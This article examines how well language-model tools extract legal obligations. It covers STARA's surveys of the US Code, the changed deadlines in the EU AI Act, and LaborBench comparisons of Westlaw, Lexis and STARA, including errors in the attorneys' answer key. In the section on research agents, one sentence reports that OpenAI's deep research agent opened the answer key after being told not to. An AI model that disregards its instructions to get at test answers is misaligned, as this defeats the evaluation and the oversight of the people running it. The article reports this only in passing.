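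A single date field leaves out much of the information in GAO's due dates. OMB has to update one set of guidance by 3 April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. It had to run a training programme by 17 October 2023 "and at least annually thereafter", so a filter that dropped past dates would wrongly remove a duty that still applies. Another entry requires OMB to brief Congress quarterly until it has put certain contract safeguards in place, and then annually until 23 December 2027, so the frequency depends on when the safeguards are in place. Several other duties have no due date but expire, such as the President's duty to carry out the National AI Initiative, which ends in January 2031.

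Such lists usually exist to track compliance. Stanford's tracker has separate columns for what the White House reported about each task, what the responsible agency reported, and what outsiders could verify. It also separates the responsible official from those who only support or advise, which takes one extra column and would have prevented two of the faults in MITRE's keys.

### When the law changes under the list

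Deleting every row that cites a rescinded order is a sensible first step, but some of the duties may survive elsewhere. Order 14110 required OMB to issue annual instructions for agencies' inventories of AI uses, under an existing statute, the Advancing American AI Act. That duty ended with the order, but the statute still requires agencies to keep inventories, and GAO still lists that requirement. OMB's March 2024 memo on how agencies should use AI, which section 10.1(b) had called for, also outlived the order. GAO reports that OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, following a new executive order, so removing its requirements from a list in January would have been about two months too early.

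Each row therefore needs a status and the date someone last checked it. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives a status for the whole document, labeling the order "now defunct". Tracking status by row takes more work, but it is necessary for state codes, which can contain expired provisions that nobody has removed.

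The EU AI Act shows how a date can change while the duty stays the same. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This was six days before many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU split this amendment from a larger package and fast-tracked it because those rules were about to apply. The December deadlines below come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The earlier phases and the August 2028 date come from the law firm CMS.

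| What applies | Date now in force | Before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The original bans on certain AI practices, and rules on AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | same |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | same |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Two further banned practices (Articles 5(ba) and 5(bb)) | 2 December 2026 | not in the Act |
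| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, likewise puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

Most of these dates are in Article 113, at the end of the Act, far from the duties they apply to. A model that extracts deployers' duties from Article 26 alone will leave the date blank or fill it in from memory. Relying on memory is risky because almost everything written about the Act before the summer of 2026 gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems. Software that reads the text as first published in 2024 will make the same mistake, even if it quotes that text accurately.

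The deadline for the marking duty also depends on when a provider's system went on the market, so a single date in the deadline field would be wrong for some companies. A provider whose image generator was on the market in July 2026 had until 2 December to comply, but one that launched its generator in September gets no extra time. The extra time also does not cover the Act's other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

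## Finding every obligation in a whole legal code

An executive order fits in one prompt, but the United States Code, which arranges the general and permanent federal statutes by subject, has about 33 million words, or roughly 44 million tokens, far more than models ordinarily accept at once. Even a model that could read it all would have to write thousands of records without skipping any, and the systems in MITRE's test skipped items in a 20,000-word document.

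A statutory survey lists every provision in a code that bears on one question, such as every report that agencies owe Congress. People rarely manage to complete one. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. *What Is the Law?*, a 2025 paper by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, uses that attempt to introduce STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, which they built at Stanford.

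Finding every obligation is hard partly because provisions of one kind are scattered across the U.S. Code. The Code has 54 titles, each on a subject, and *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) reports over 54,000 sections. Surani and colleagues found reporting duties in 50 of the 54 titles, so reading only the likely chapters would miss some.

Keyword search works badly too. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) lists about a dozen terms Congress uses for the reports it requires, including "assessment", "strategy", "certification" and "briefing". Marchsteiner (2021) warns in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* that a broad search returns too much text to sift, while a narrow one misses real duties. Retrieval-augmented generation also doesn't help when thousands of passages are relevant.

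### A fragment of 39 words

The other difficulty is that a single paragraph of a code may mean very little on its own. Surani and colleagues give the example of 22 U.S.C. 9682(a)(1)(C), from the law that created the US International Development Finance Corporation. This 39-word paragraph begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved or additional costs incurred" and goes on to discuss moving agencies and staff to "the Corporation". It contains no command, no date and no mention of who must act. In the official text on GovInfo, all three are in the lead-in, the half-sentence above items (A) to (C).

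| Field | Entry | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Assignee | the President | lead-in |
| Action | send a reorganisation plan | lead-in |
| Deadline and trigger date | 120 days after 5 October 2018 | lead-in |
| Recipients | four named committees of the House and Senate | a definition elsewhere in the chapter |
| Which corporation | the US International Development Finance Corporation | a definition elsewhere in the chapter |
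| One topic the plan must cover | savings and costs from the transfer | paragraph (C) |

For comparison, Surani and colleagues show an ordinary retrieval system that fetched paragraph (C) and two neighbouring provisions but missed the lead-in. One of those provisions requires the President to consult the committees at least 15 days before sending the plan. A model given that text would have found a party and a deadline, but the deadline belongs to a different duty. Splitting the law at every number can also cause a miscount, since (A), (B) and (C) are topics of one plan, not three obligations.

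The 120 days ended on 2 February 2019. Trump's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Reorganization Plan* (2019) is dated 8 March, 34 days late. A memorandum that September, Federal Register's *Delegation of Functions and Authorities* (2019), cited the same section when it delegated functions under the Act to the head of the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, the new Corporation's predecessor. The paragraph in the Code includes none of this, so a record extracted from it would show the President's duty as still outstanding.

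### How STARA reads a code

1. A parser splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy. One immigration section has eight levels of nesting.
2. The software regroups these units into pieces of about 1,000 words. In trials, pieces under 100 words often lacked context and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.
3. It adds up to four kinds of context to each piece: the headings above it, definitions of the terms it uses, the lead-in, and any later text that modifies it.
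4. The user describes what to look for, with examples if possible, and names the fields to extract. A model expands this into a detailed prompt with criteria to apply in order.
5. A deliberately broad keyword filter picks out several thousand candidates. The user can switch it off and pay to process everything.
6. Llama 3.3 70B judges each candidate separately, gives its reasons and fills in the fields.

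Definitions need the most care in step 3 because many apply only to part of a code. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so STARA attaches those definitions only to provisions in that chapter.

Step 6 distinguishes STARA from ordinary retrieval. Passages don't have to outrank one another, so STARA treats the thousandth relevant provision the same way as the first. It uses an ordinary model, the same one Dal Pont and colleagues used on EU law, and a stronger one could replace it.

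Both methods depend on a keyword filter. Surani and colleagues also tried filtering by similarity of meaning, but this missed many matches.

### Three surveys

The main test covered reports that federal agencies owe Congress, which the Clerk of the House lists every year. Surani and colleagues counted 5,778 reports in the 2024 edition, required by 1,449 sections of the Code. They also ran STARA on federal crimes, using a list researchers had compiled in 2019, and on San Francisco's commissions and advisory bodies.

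| Survey | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress (sections) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Federal crimes (provisions) | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

STARA flagged 6,814 sections as requiring reports, nearly five times as many as the Clerk's list contains. Surani and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 and found 48 correct (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). If that 96% precision held for all 6,814 sections, about 270 would be wrong, nearly all of them sections that are not on the Clerk's list.

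That is still a very good result for a search through 54,000 sections. Only about 0.6% of the sections with no reporting duty would have been wrongly flagged, so precision did not collapse the way it can when obligations are rare.

San Francisco is the only one of the three that includes a comparison with people. Two city employees searched part of the municipal code for about two hours and found 21 and 30 of its 35 known commissions. STARA found all 111 in the full text, which includes 15,833 city resolutions, in 20 minutes using $0.86 of computing. The paper estimates that the equivalent human work would take 8.5 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. That cost seems high for the hours, and the $0.86 excludes the labour of preparing the text and checking the results.

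### What 99.5% recall leaves out

Surani and colleagues calculated recall by comparing section numbers. They first dropped repealed and expired sections from the Clerk's list. They then read each apparent miss and dropped any section they judged to contain no relevant duty. This is reasonable because the Clerk's list has errors, but they did not check the matching sections in the same way. After these removals, recall of 99.5% means about seven missed sections.

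A section counted as found if STARA returned anything from it. The Clerk's list averages four reports per section, so STARA could have missed three out of four and still received a perfect score. The published data suggest that it did miss some reports. Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* contains 10,954 reporting requirements. If these included all 5,778 on the Clerk's list, only 5,176 would remain for the 5,365 new sections, each of which must have at least one.

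Either STARA missed some of the Clerk's reports within sections it was credited with finding, or the two lists are counted differently. Counting probably explains much of the difference, because the Clerk's list is arranged by agency, and one section that binds many agencies can take up many rows.

A bigger problem is that the Clerk's list covers reports due to Congress but leaves out those due to its committees, as Schuman (2024) pointed out in testimony to the House. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach* puts the number left out at "many thousands". The Congressional Research Service examined 3,359 reporting requirements enacted in 2017 and 2018 and found that most were for reports to committees. Many of STARA's 5,365 new sections are therefore probably ones the Clerk never meant to list, rather than ones people had looked for and missed. The reorganisation plan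 in section 9682, for example, was due to four committees.

Recall was measured only on sections that people had already found, so recall on the others is unknown. Surani and colleagues assume that STARA's misses are unrelated to the gaps in the human lists, though they acknowledge that both rely on keywords. The assumption looks weak for crimes, because the 2019 list came from searching for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned" and so contains the crimes that a keyword filter is most likely to let through.

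In a later test with a more independent answer key, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) ran STARA over the codes of all 50 states and checked the results against 1,831 reports that California tracks in a state database (*The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*). Recall was 92.2%. The keyword filter missed 27 reports, although it had 16 broad terms, including "report", "submit" and "plan". The model rejected another 115, mostly because of disagreements over what counts as a report, and Ho and colleagues counted all of these as errors.

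A looser prompt and a wider filter raised recall to 97.1% but returned over 14,000 results for California alone, many of them routine exchanges of information. Agency staff preferred the shorter list.

This run did not use STARA's added context, so its 92.2% recall does not directly correct the 99.5% figure. STARA would have missed about 33 sections if its recall were 99.5% throughout the US Code, but about 440 if it were 99.5% on the Clerk's sections and 92.2% on all the others. Reading a sample of the sections that STARA rejected would help show which estimate is closer.

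Even a perfect search of the Code would miss some duties. Marchsteiner explains that the Code contains only general and permanent law, so a one-time report required by an annual spending act may appear only in the act itself. More than half of the 3,359 requirements from 2017 and 2018 came from four spending and defence acts. Regulations and executive orders impose further duties, which STARA's survey did not cover.

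### What each kind of context added

To find out which parts of STARA matter, Surani and colleagues ran the survey of federal crimes four times, adding components each time. Besides measuring precision and recall, they checked whether the model had correctly and completely extracted the forbidden conduct, the severity (felony, misdemeanour or both) and the penalty. They judged 50 provisions for each version, and a record passed only if all three fields were right.

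| Version | Precision | Recall | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text, basic instructions | 0.58 | 0.990 | 14 of 50 |
| + detailed criteria and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 | 16 of 50 |
| + lead-ins and following text | 0.96 | 0.984 | 35 of 50 |
| + headings, definitions and cross-references | 0.98 | 0.998 | 38 of 50 |

Including lead-ins and following text improved the results most, more than doubling the number of correct records. A better prompt helped the model tell crimes from civil penalties but barely improved the extracted fields, presumably because a model can't extract a penalty that is missing from its text.

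In the last row, the gain of three correct records out of 50 could easily be chance, and so could the rise in precision. On the project page of Surani and colleagues, precision stays at 0.96. The improvement in recall is more convincing because it is measured against the whole list of known crimes, and the number missed fell from about 24 to about 3. The researchers added the components in one fixed order, so definitions might have contributed more if they had been added first.

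Every version found at least 98% of the known crimes. Surani and colleagues suggest that text defining a crime is easy to spot, but warn that other kinds of provision may not be. Paragraph (C) of section 9682, for example, is hard to spot without its lead-in.

The full system found the right provisions with 98% precision, but it still got at least one of three fields about them wrong in 12 of 50 records, for an accuracy of 76%. The lower figure may be the most useful number in the paper for anyone building a list of obligations. There is no such score for reports to Congress, where the fields would include the agency and the due date. Stanford RegLab advises users of the published data to verify important details against the statutes.

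### Research agents and Westlaw

Surani and colleagues gave the same task, listing all federal crimes, to three commercial products. Two were "deep research" agents from OpenAI and Google, which search the web by themselves and write a report. The third was a survey tool from Westlaw, a legal database. Each product had three attempts, and the table shows the attempt with the best recall.

| System | Recall | Precision | Provisions found |
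|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.044 | 0.88 | 84 |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 0.072 | 0.42 | 113 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.144 | 0.89 | 282 |
| STARA | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1,983 |

STARA found seven times as many provisions as Gemini. (The paper's text mistakenly gives the figure as "17 times".) The researchers discarded the runs in which OpenAI's agent opened the answer key after they had told it not to.

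Westlaw's figures are inconsistent. If it returned 113 provisions and 42% were right, it found about 47 crimes, but a recall of 7.2% would mean it found about 106. The numbers fit better if 113 counts only the correct provisions, out of about 272 returned. Westlaw also cited 121 provisions that do not exist. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these as more than half of its results, but on this reading they would be about 44%.

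Most of what the agents listed was correct, so their low recall probably has little to do with how well their models read law. The agents are built to gather some sources and summarise them in a single line of research, whereas STARA runs the same question on thousands of provisions and collects the answers. STARA later also did well against commercial tools on states' unemployment insurance law.

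The comparison tested products from early 2025. An agent could now do much of what STARA does by downloading the Code and writing a program to go through it section by section, but the comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

### Reports that nobody can find

Surani and colleagues used the list to check whether agencies were meeting their duties. Since October 2023, the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act has required agencies to send many of their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which posts them on GovInfo. STARA identified 1,119 reports in the Code that the Act covers. Only 42 of them, under 4%, were on GovInfo, and 98 were noted in the Congressional Record, the official account of Congress's proceedings. The researchers then searched online for a random sample of 55 of the remaining reports and found 12. These figures suggest that about 30% of the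 reports were available online.

The figure of 42 probably understates compliance. GPO had posted 500 reports by October 2024, and the paper does not explain how the researchers matched them to duties. Matching is difficult because the filings and the law share no identifier. Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026) tried to match 1,057 filings to the 3,297 duties that its software extracted from the Clerk's list. Comparing legal citations linked filings to only 92 duties. Having a language model pick the matching duty for each filing, with software checks on its choice, raised that to 266.

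The Act's coverage is also open to argument. It covers reports owed to the House or Senate under statutes of any age, but reports owed to committees only under newer statutes, and it exempts several committees altogether. STARA decided whether the Act covered each report. Surani and colleagues checked 50 of these decisions and found no errors.

Even so, 266 out of 3,297 is only 8%, and the Coalition concludes that most of the reports due for deposit are missing, however strictly one reads the Act. An agency may have written a missing report and sent it only to Congress, or never written it, and it is impossible to tell which from either study.

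The Coalition's project also shows how easily an extraction error can be mistaken for a finding about compliance. The Clerk's list is a 476-page PDF with sideways text on all but six pages. The software skipped those six pages and missed 47 duties, including all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. When the team asked a language model to recall which statute required a given report, it was right in one case out of eight, and the team stopped using answers from memory.

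Conversely, 395 filings matched nothing on the Clerk's list. One was the Education Department's *Condition of Education*, an annual report that 20 U.S.C. 9545 requires.

A full list can also reveal duties that no longer serve a purpose. The Federal Reserve Board must report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government stopped making those coins for circulation in 2012, and the Board has recommended ending the requirement ever since, but it still files the report. The San Francisco city attorney's office used STARA to list the city's own reporting duties, which led to a bill to abolish or amend 36% of them.

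## Comparing the law of fifty states, and errors in the human answer key

A company with staff in several states has to find the same rule in several codes, and every legislature words it differently. Lawyers therefore compile fifty-state surveys, tables showing which states have a given rule. Westlaw and Lexis, the two big American legal databases, now sell AI tools that produce these tables. The most thorough test of these tools uses unemployment insurance law, for which government attorneys already publish a survey that can serve as an answer key.

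### What LaborBench asks

States write their own unemployment insurance laws within a federal framework, so the laws cover the same topics but differ in the details. About half a dozen attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months on each edition of a 200-page set of tables comparing these laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers. Some answers are numbers or short texts, but the published tests use only yes-or-no questions, such as whether claimants in a given state can have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

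These questions test whether a model can tell that a provision exists, but not whether it can name the assignee or the deadline. Many of the provisions also aren't obligations. For example, a law that lets the state agency deduct a debt from someone's benefits is a permission. A model can also get full credit for a correct answer that cites the wrong section.

Many of the "no" answers are inferred from a state's absence from a table. Hariri and Ho made 1,272 questions from 20 of the attorneys' tables. One table lists only the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. The researchers turned it into a question about every state and used "no" as the answer for states not listed. If the attorneys overlooked a state, or read the category more narrowly than the question's wording implies, that "no" may be wrong.

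### Five models with ordinary retrieval

The first tests, published in 2025, used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. All five date from 2024, and several are the cheaper models in their families, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The three models tested without any legal text averaged 53.6% accuracy, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With retrieval-augmented generation, which gave the models up to five sections of the state's law, the average rose to 65.6%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best accuracy (71.6%) and DeepSeek V3 the best F1 (0.691).

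Most of the errors came after the search step. When Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand, the right section was among the five retrieved in 93% of cases, but the model cited it in only 73%. Even when it cited the right section, fewer than four in five of its answers were correct. In one mistake they describe, Gemini gave the threshold for covering an employer as 20 days under Colorado law and 20 weeks under federal law, though both cover an employer who had at least one worker on 20 days, each in a different week.

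Results varied widely between states. F1 with retrieval ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas, so a company that operates only in Virginia should expect worse results than the average.

### Westlaw, Lexis and STARA

In March 2026 Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested three specialised tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types. Two were the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. The third was STARA, the Stanford system that has a model judge each candidate provision separately. These are the figures in their results table:

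| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RAG (2025 tests) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The paper's text gives different figures for the first two rows, with an F1 of 73% for always answering "yes" and an accuracy of 70% for ordinary RAG. Afane and colleagues label the RAG row as the best model, but it matches the average from the 2025 paper. STARA's lead over the actual best, Gemini's 71.6%, is 11 points instead of 17.

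The baseline matters because Afane and colleagues conclude from it that both commercial tools did worse than blind guessing on F1. Let $p$ be the share of questions whose answer is "yes". Westlaw missed 9% of those, or $0.09p$. Its precision was 0.50, so it gave as many wrong "yes" answers as right ones, or $0.91p$ of each. Its errors therefore add up to $p$, and its accuracy of 0.58 means that $p$ is 0.42. The STARA and Lexis rows imply almost the same share. Always answering "yes" would then have an F1 of about 0.59, which Westlaw beats and Lexis does not. Always answering "no" would be right 58% of the time, as often as Westlaw.

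The two commercial tools make opposite errors. Westlaw wrongly answered "yes" 596 times, compared with 181 for STARA and 97 for Lexis, and a user would have to read the cited sections to rule these out. Lexis was usually right when it listed a state, but it missed 71% of the states it should have listed, which is the worse fault for someone looking for duties.

STARA is much slower, taking about 20 minutes per state for a batch of five questions. The whole test took days, which is still far less than six months of attorneys' time.

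### How the answers went wrong

Many errors came from confusing similar legal concepts. To decide who qualifies for benefits, states normally look at earnings in the first four of the last five completed quarters, the "base period". Some offer an *alternative* base period, usually the last four quarters, to anyone whose earnings in the normal one were too low. Others offer an *extended* base period, which looks further back for people who could not work because of an injury. Westlaw's list of states with an alternative base period included Kentucky, citing a section that uses the term "extended base period" throughout.

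STARA made a similar mistake with powers. It answered "yes" for Michigan to the question of whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. It based this on a section that lets the agency share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp programme but doesn't authorise any deduction.

Expired rules that remain in the code caused many of STARA's errors. It answered that Michigan "uses a weekly wage method" to set benefits, but the rule it quoted covers only benefit years that began before 1 October 2000. For Indiana, it correctly described a rule as historical but still answered "yes". Afane and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt never specified whether expired rules count, which partly explains these errors. Anyone compiling current obligations should tell the model how to treat expired rules.

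Exceptions also cause trouble, because they may cover less than a quick reading suggests. Utah's code bars the department from recovering "attorney fees and costs" when its own error caused an overpayment. Another subsection still requires the recipient to repay the money regardless of fault, but a reader could mistake the exception for a waiver of the debt.

Westlaw sometimes stated rules that were not in the law it cited. It answered that Tennessee employers can make voluntary contributions to lower their tax rate, and that they must do so within 120 days of the start of the rate year. The section it cited mentions neither the contributions nor the 120 days. In an obligation record, this would appear as a precise deadline with a real citation, and a reader would have to open the section to discover that the deadline was invented.

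Other errors arose before any model read the law. STARA missed 69 provisions by the paper's count (its published recall implies about 90), and 24 of them came from two questions. One asks whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. States word such rules in many ways, and STARA's keyword filters discarded some of them, even though the filters were broad, with one pattern for each batch of five questions.

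The other question asks whether a claimant may look only for part-time work. Utah, Oregon and Nevada allow this through regulations or agency policy, but STARA searched only statutes. The attorneys' survey marks such rules, so the key counted them. Even a perfect reading of the statutes would have produced wrong answers to these questions, and a company that extracts its duties from statutes alone would likewise miss those set by regulations or agency policy.

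Lexis gave different answers depending on how the researchers ran the query. They asked it about 24 combinations of state and question, first in a survey of all states and then three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. On whether states exclude members of the National Guard from coverage, seven of eight answers changed. Westlaw answered "yes" to all 24 both times, and seven of those answers were wrong.

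### Vendors' replies and later tests

LexisNexis' *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025) promised corporate lawyers "a complete 50-state survey in just minutes". Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, appears to have replied publicly to the 2026 study, though both had answered an earlier Stanford study of their research tools. Thomson Reuters objected that the Stanford researchers had used the wrong product, according to *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) on the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer. After Stanford put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at 42%, the company claimed about 90% in internal tests "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024).

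The first objection does not apply to the 2026 study, which tested the products sold for fifty-state surveys. The second is stronger. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers left out the definitions and background they gave STARA and Lexis, and they could not ask Westlaw every question. In their example prompts for a question on alcohol and drug testing, the Westlaw version is instead about whether a state counts employers other than the last one when it disqualifies people for gross misconduct. This may be a mistake made in preparing the example, but if the researchers sent that prompt, they caused some of Westlaw's errors.

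Westlaw and Lexis also disagreed in a small comparison in April 2026. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) describes asking both products for a survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing someone. Lexis had an entry for Mississippi and Westlaw did not. For California, Westlaw offered possibly relevant statutes and Lexis found none. An older Westlaw tool, which uses a human-made index and no generative AI, returned results for all fifty states. The librarians had no answer key, and this area of law comes mostly from court decisions, so "no statutes" may often be the right answer.

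Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), an independent test of legal research, included only one fifty-state question among its 200. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part. Of the four AI products that did, Counsel Stack timed out on that question and Alexi summarised a secondary source. ChatGPT and a group of practising lawyers gave substantively correct and complete answers but cited only a handful of public sources. This is a single question, but it suggests that by mid-2025 a general-purpose product could handle such a survey on at least some topics. Vals AI also found that two of its questions named the wrong jurisdiction, although law firms had helped to write them.

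### 135 provisions the attorneys had left out

LaborBench's key had many more errors. Afane and colleagues noticed the problem on a question about programmes that let unemployed people collect benefits while they start a business. The attorneys had listed ten states. STARA found nine of these and five others, and after reading the statutes, the researchers judged that all five belonged on the list. They then checked every case in which STARA had answered "yes" and the key "no".

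| STARA's 181 apparent false positives | Cases |
|---|---|
| Provision exists and the attorneys' survey omits it | 135 |
| STARA misread the law | 44 |
| STARA cited another state's law | 2 |

Some of the omissions are clear. According to the survey, California forgives overpaid benefits only in cases of financial hardship. But under Section 1375 of the state's code, California also forgives them when the recipient was not at fault and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", or when the employer induced the overpayment.

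Counting the 135 cases as correct raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 0.76 to 0.94. If the researchers judged every case correctly, the answer key was wrong on at least 8% of the questions.

The attorneys were probably right to leave out Missouri, which is counted among the 135 as a state whose alternative base period they overlooked. The Missouri General Assembly created it in 2009 with *House Bill No. 1075*, but the section "shall not take effect" until the US Secretary of Labor certifies it. According to a note in Justia's *2020 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2020), the Department of Labor had not done so by the time the state republished its statutes in 2016. The clause is still in the text in FindLaw's *Missouri Revised Statutes Title XVIII. Labor and Industrial Relations § 288.501* (2025). Unless the certification came later, the section never took effect. Afane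 and colleagues mention its contingent provisions but still count it as an omission, even though they count expired rules in Michigan and Indiana as errors.

One case hardly changes the total, but there are other reasons for doubt. The omissions cluster in a few categories, the largest being overpayment waivers. On whether pensions unconnected to recent work reduce someone's benefits, STARA reported 16 states that the attorneys had left out. Oversight could explain two or three omissions, but 16 look more like a difference in how the question was interpreted. The survey gives no citations that would show how the attorneys interpreted it.

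The reviewers also knew whose answers they were checking, and the team includes researchers who helped build STARA. The team reports no reply from the Department of Labor.

### Why the 92% does not belong beside 58% and 64%

Afane and colleagues applied the full correction only to STARA. For Westlaw and Lexis they checked a few questions by hand, because reviewing all 596 of Westlaw's apparent false positives would have taken too long. Over five questions, 11 of Westlaw's 84 apparent false positives and 5 of Lexis's 13 were correct. The two products' scores of 58% and 64% therefore partly reflect errors in the answer key, and the fair comparison is with STARA's uncorrected 83%.

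Correcting 135 of the 1,647 answers can raise or lower a score by at most about eight points, which would put Westlaw between 50% and 66% and Lexis between 56% and 72%. Lexis would probably lose points, because each provision the attorneys omitted that Lexis also failed to list would change from a correct "no" to a miss, and Lexis failed to list most of the provisions the attorneys did record. Westlaw, which answers "yes" readily, would probably gain a few points and might overtake Lexis. Omissions that only the rivals spotted could add a little to their scores, but STARA would very likely stay first.

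STARA's 92% is probably a little high as well. The researchers rechecked its "yes" answers that had been marked wrong but not the questions on which it and the attorneys agreed, so the review could raise the score but not lower it. Testers of medical diagnostics call this discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on its problems.

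STARA found 87% of the provisions that the attorneys listed. If it finds the ones they omitted at the same rate, the 135 omissions it found imply about 155 in all, including about 20 that neither STARA nor the attorneys noticed. Counting those 20 as errors would lower STARA's accuracy to roughly 90% to 91%. The drop would be larger if STARA and the attorneys tend to overlook the same oddly worded provisions, which is plausible because STARA relies on a keyword filter.

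### What a faulty key does to a score

If the key is right on a share $k$ of yes-or-no questions, and a system is truly right on a share $a$, then the system matches the key whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, its measured accuracy is

$$m = ak + (1-a)(1-k)$$

With $k = 0.92$, a perfect system scores 92%, a system that is truly 90% accurate scores about 84%, and one that is truly 60% accurate scores about 58%. An imperfect key therefore lowers the scores of good systems more than those of bad ones and makes the gap between them look smaller. A score of 97% on the uncorrected LaborBench would also be suspicious, because the system would have to be reproducing the attorneys' mistakes, perhaps after seeing the survey in training.

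The formula gives too high a score when a system and the people who wrote the key make the same mistakes. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, warn that errors in a reference test bias estimates of a new test's performance. In legal extraction, shared mistakes are most likely when a model helped write the key or when the lawyers found their provisions with the same keywords the software uses.

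People who compile lists from long texts are more likely to leave things out than to make them up, so errors in an answer key tend to be omissions. A correct find that is missing from the key counts as a false positive. That is why correcting the key raised STARA's precision by 18 points and its recall by only 2. Published precision on such keys is often too low, and recall may be too high because it is measured only on provisions in the key.

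The problem also occurs outside law. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that single annotators missed factual errors in medical answers that an expert adjudicator later confirmed, and that the same pattern appeared in a second data set made by others.

Keys also contain questions on which competent people disagree, as the two annotators of *EURO-5K* did on about one sentence in five. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) looked at French court decisions that apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Legal experts were more likely to have disagreed about the passages that produced false positives, with odds of disagreement 1.28 to 2.91 times as high, depending on the model. A model's apparent false positives are therefore a good place to start looking for mistakes in a key. To avoid favouring the model, reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which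 it and the key agree, and should not know which answers came from the model and which from the key.

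## Matching obligations to company policies and judging compliance

A company with an accurate list of its obligations still has to check whether it meets them. Compliance tools update the list when the law changes, look for the internal policy that covers each obligation, flag obligations that no policy covers properly, and compare the company's records with what the law requires.

The GDPR requires a company to tell customers when its answer to their request will be late. Suppose a company's written procedure gives staff six weeks to do this. A request arrives on 3 March, and the notice goes out on 8 April.

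| Step | What goes in | What comes out | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change | the stored law and the newly published text | the provisions that differ and the rows they affect | Article 12(3) is the same, so the row stays |
| Extract | the changed provisions and their context | new or revised obligation records | nothing to do |
| Map to policy | obligation records and company policies | each obligation with its closest policy clause | the notice duty next to the six-week clause |
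| Flag gaps | those pairs | a label: compliant, partial gap or full gap | partial gap, because the clause allows too long |
| Judge the evidence | the obligation and records of what happened | met, breached, not yet due or unknown | breached, because the deadline was 3 April |

A tool that checked the notice only against the procedure would find nothing wrong, since six weeks from 3 March is 14 April. Compliance tools therefore have to compare the policy with the law before they check conduct.

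### Detecting a change in the law

Ordinary software can compare two versions of a law word by word, but tracing an amendment to everything it altered can be hard. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) gives an example from Brazil. A search for "Constitutional Amendment No. 26" finds the amendment but may miss the articles it changed, because their current text need not mention it. The paper proposes a graph that stores each amendment as an event linked to every provision it added, altered or revoked, so software can follow the links instead of matching words.

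A compliance team also needs to know whether a change matters. *DOCKET* used gpt-5-mini to sort 12,812 differences between proposed and final US rules into 14 types, for $2.57 in total. The types include a tighter threshold, a removed exception, a shorter timeline and a cosmetic edit. The same method could compare the old and new versions of a law in force, so staff could skip the cosmetic edits and reopen the rows with a new deadline.

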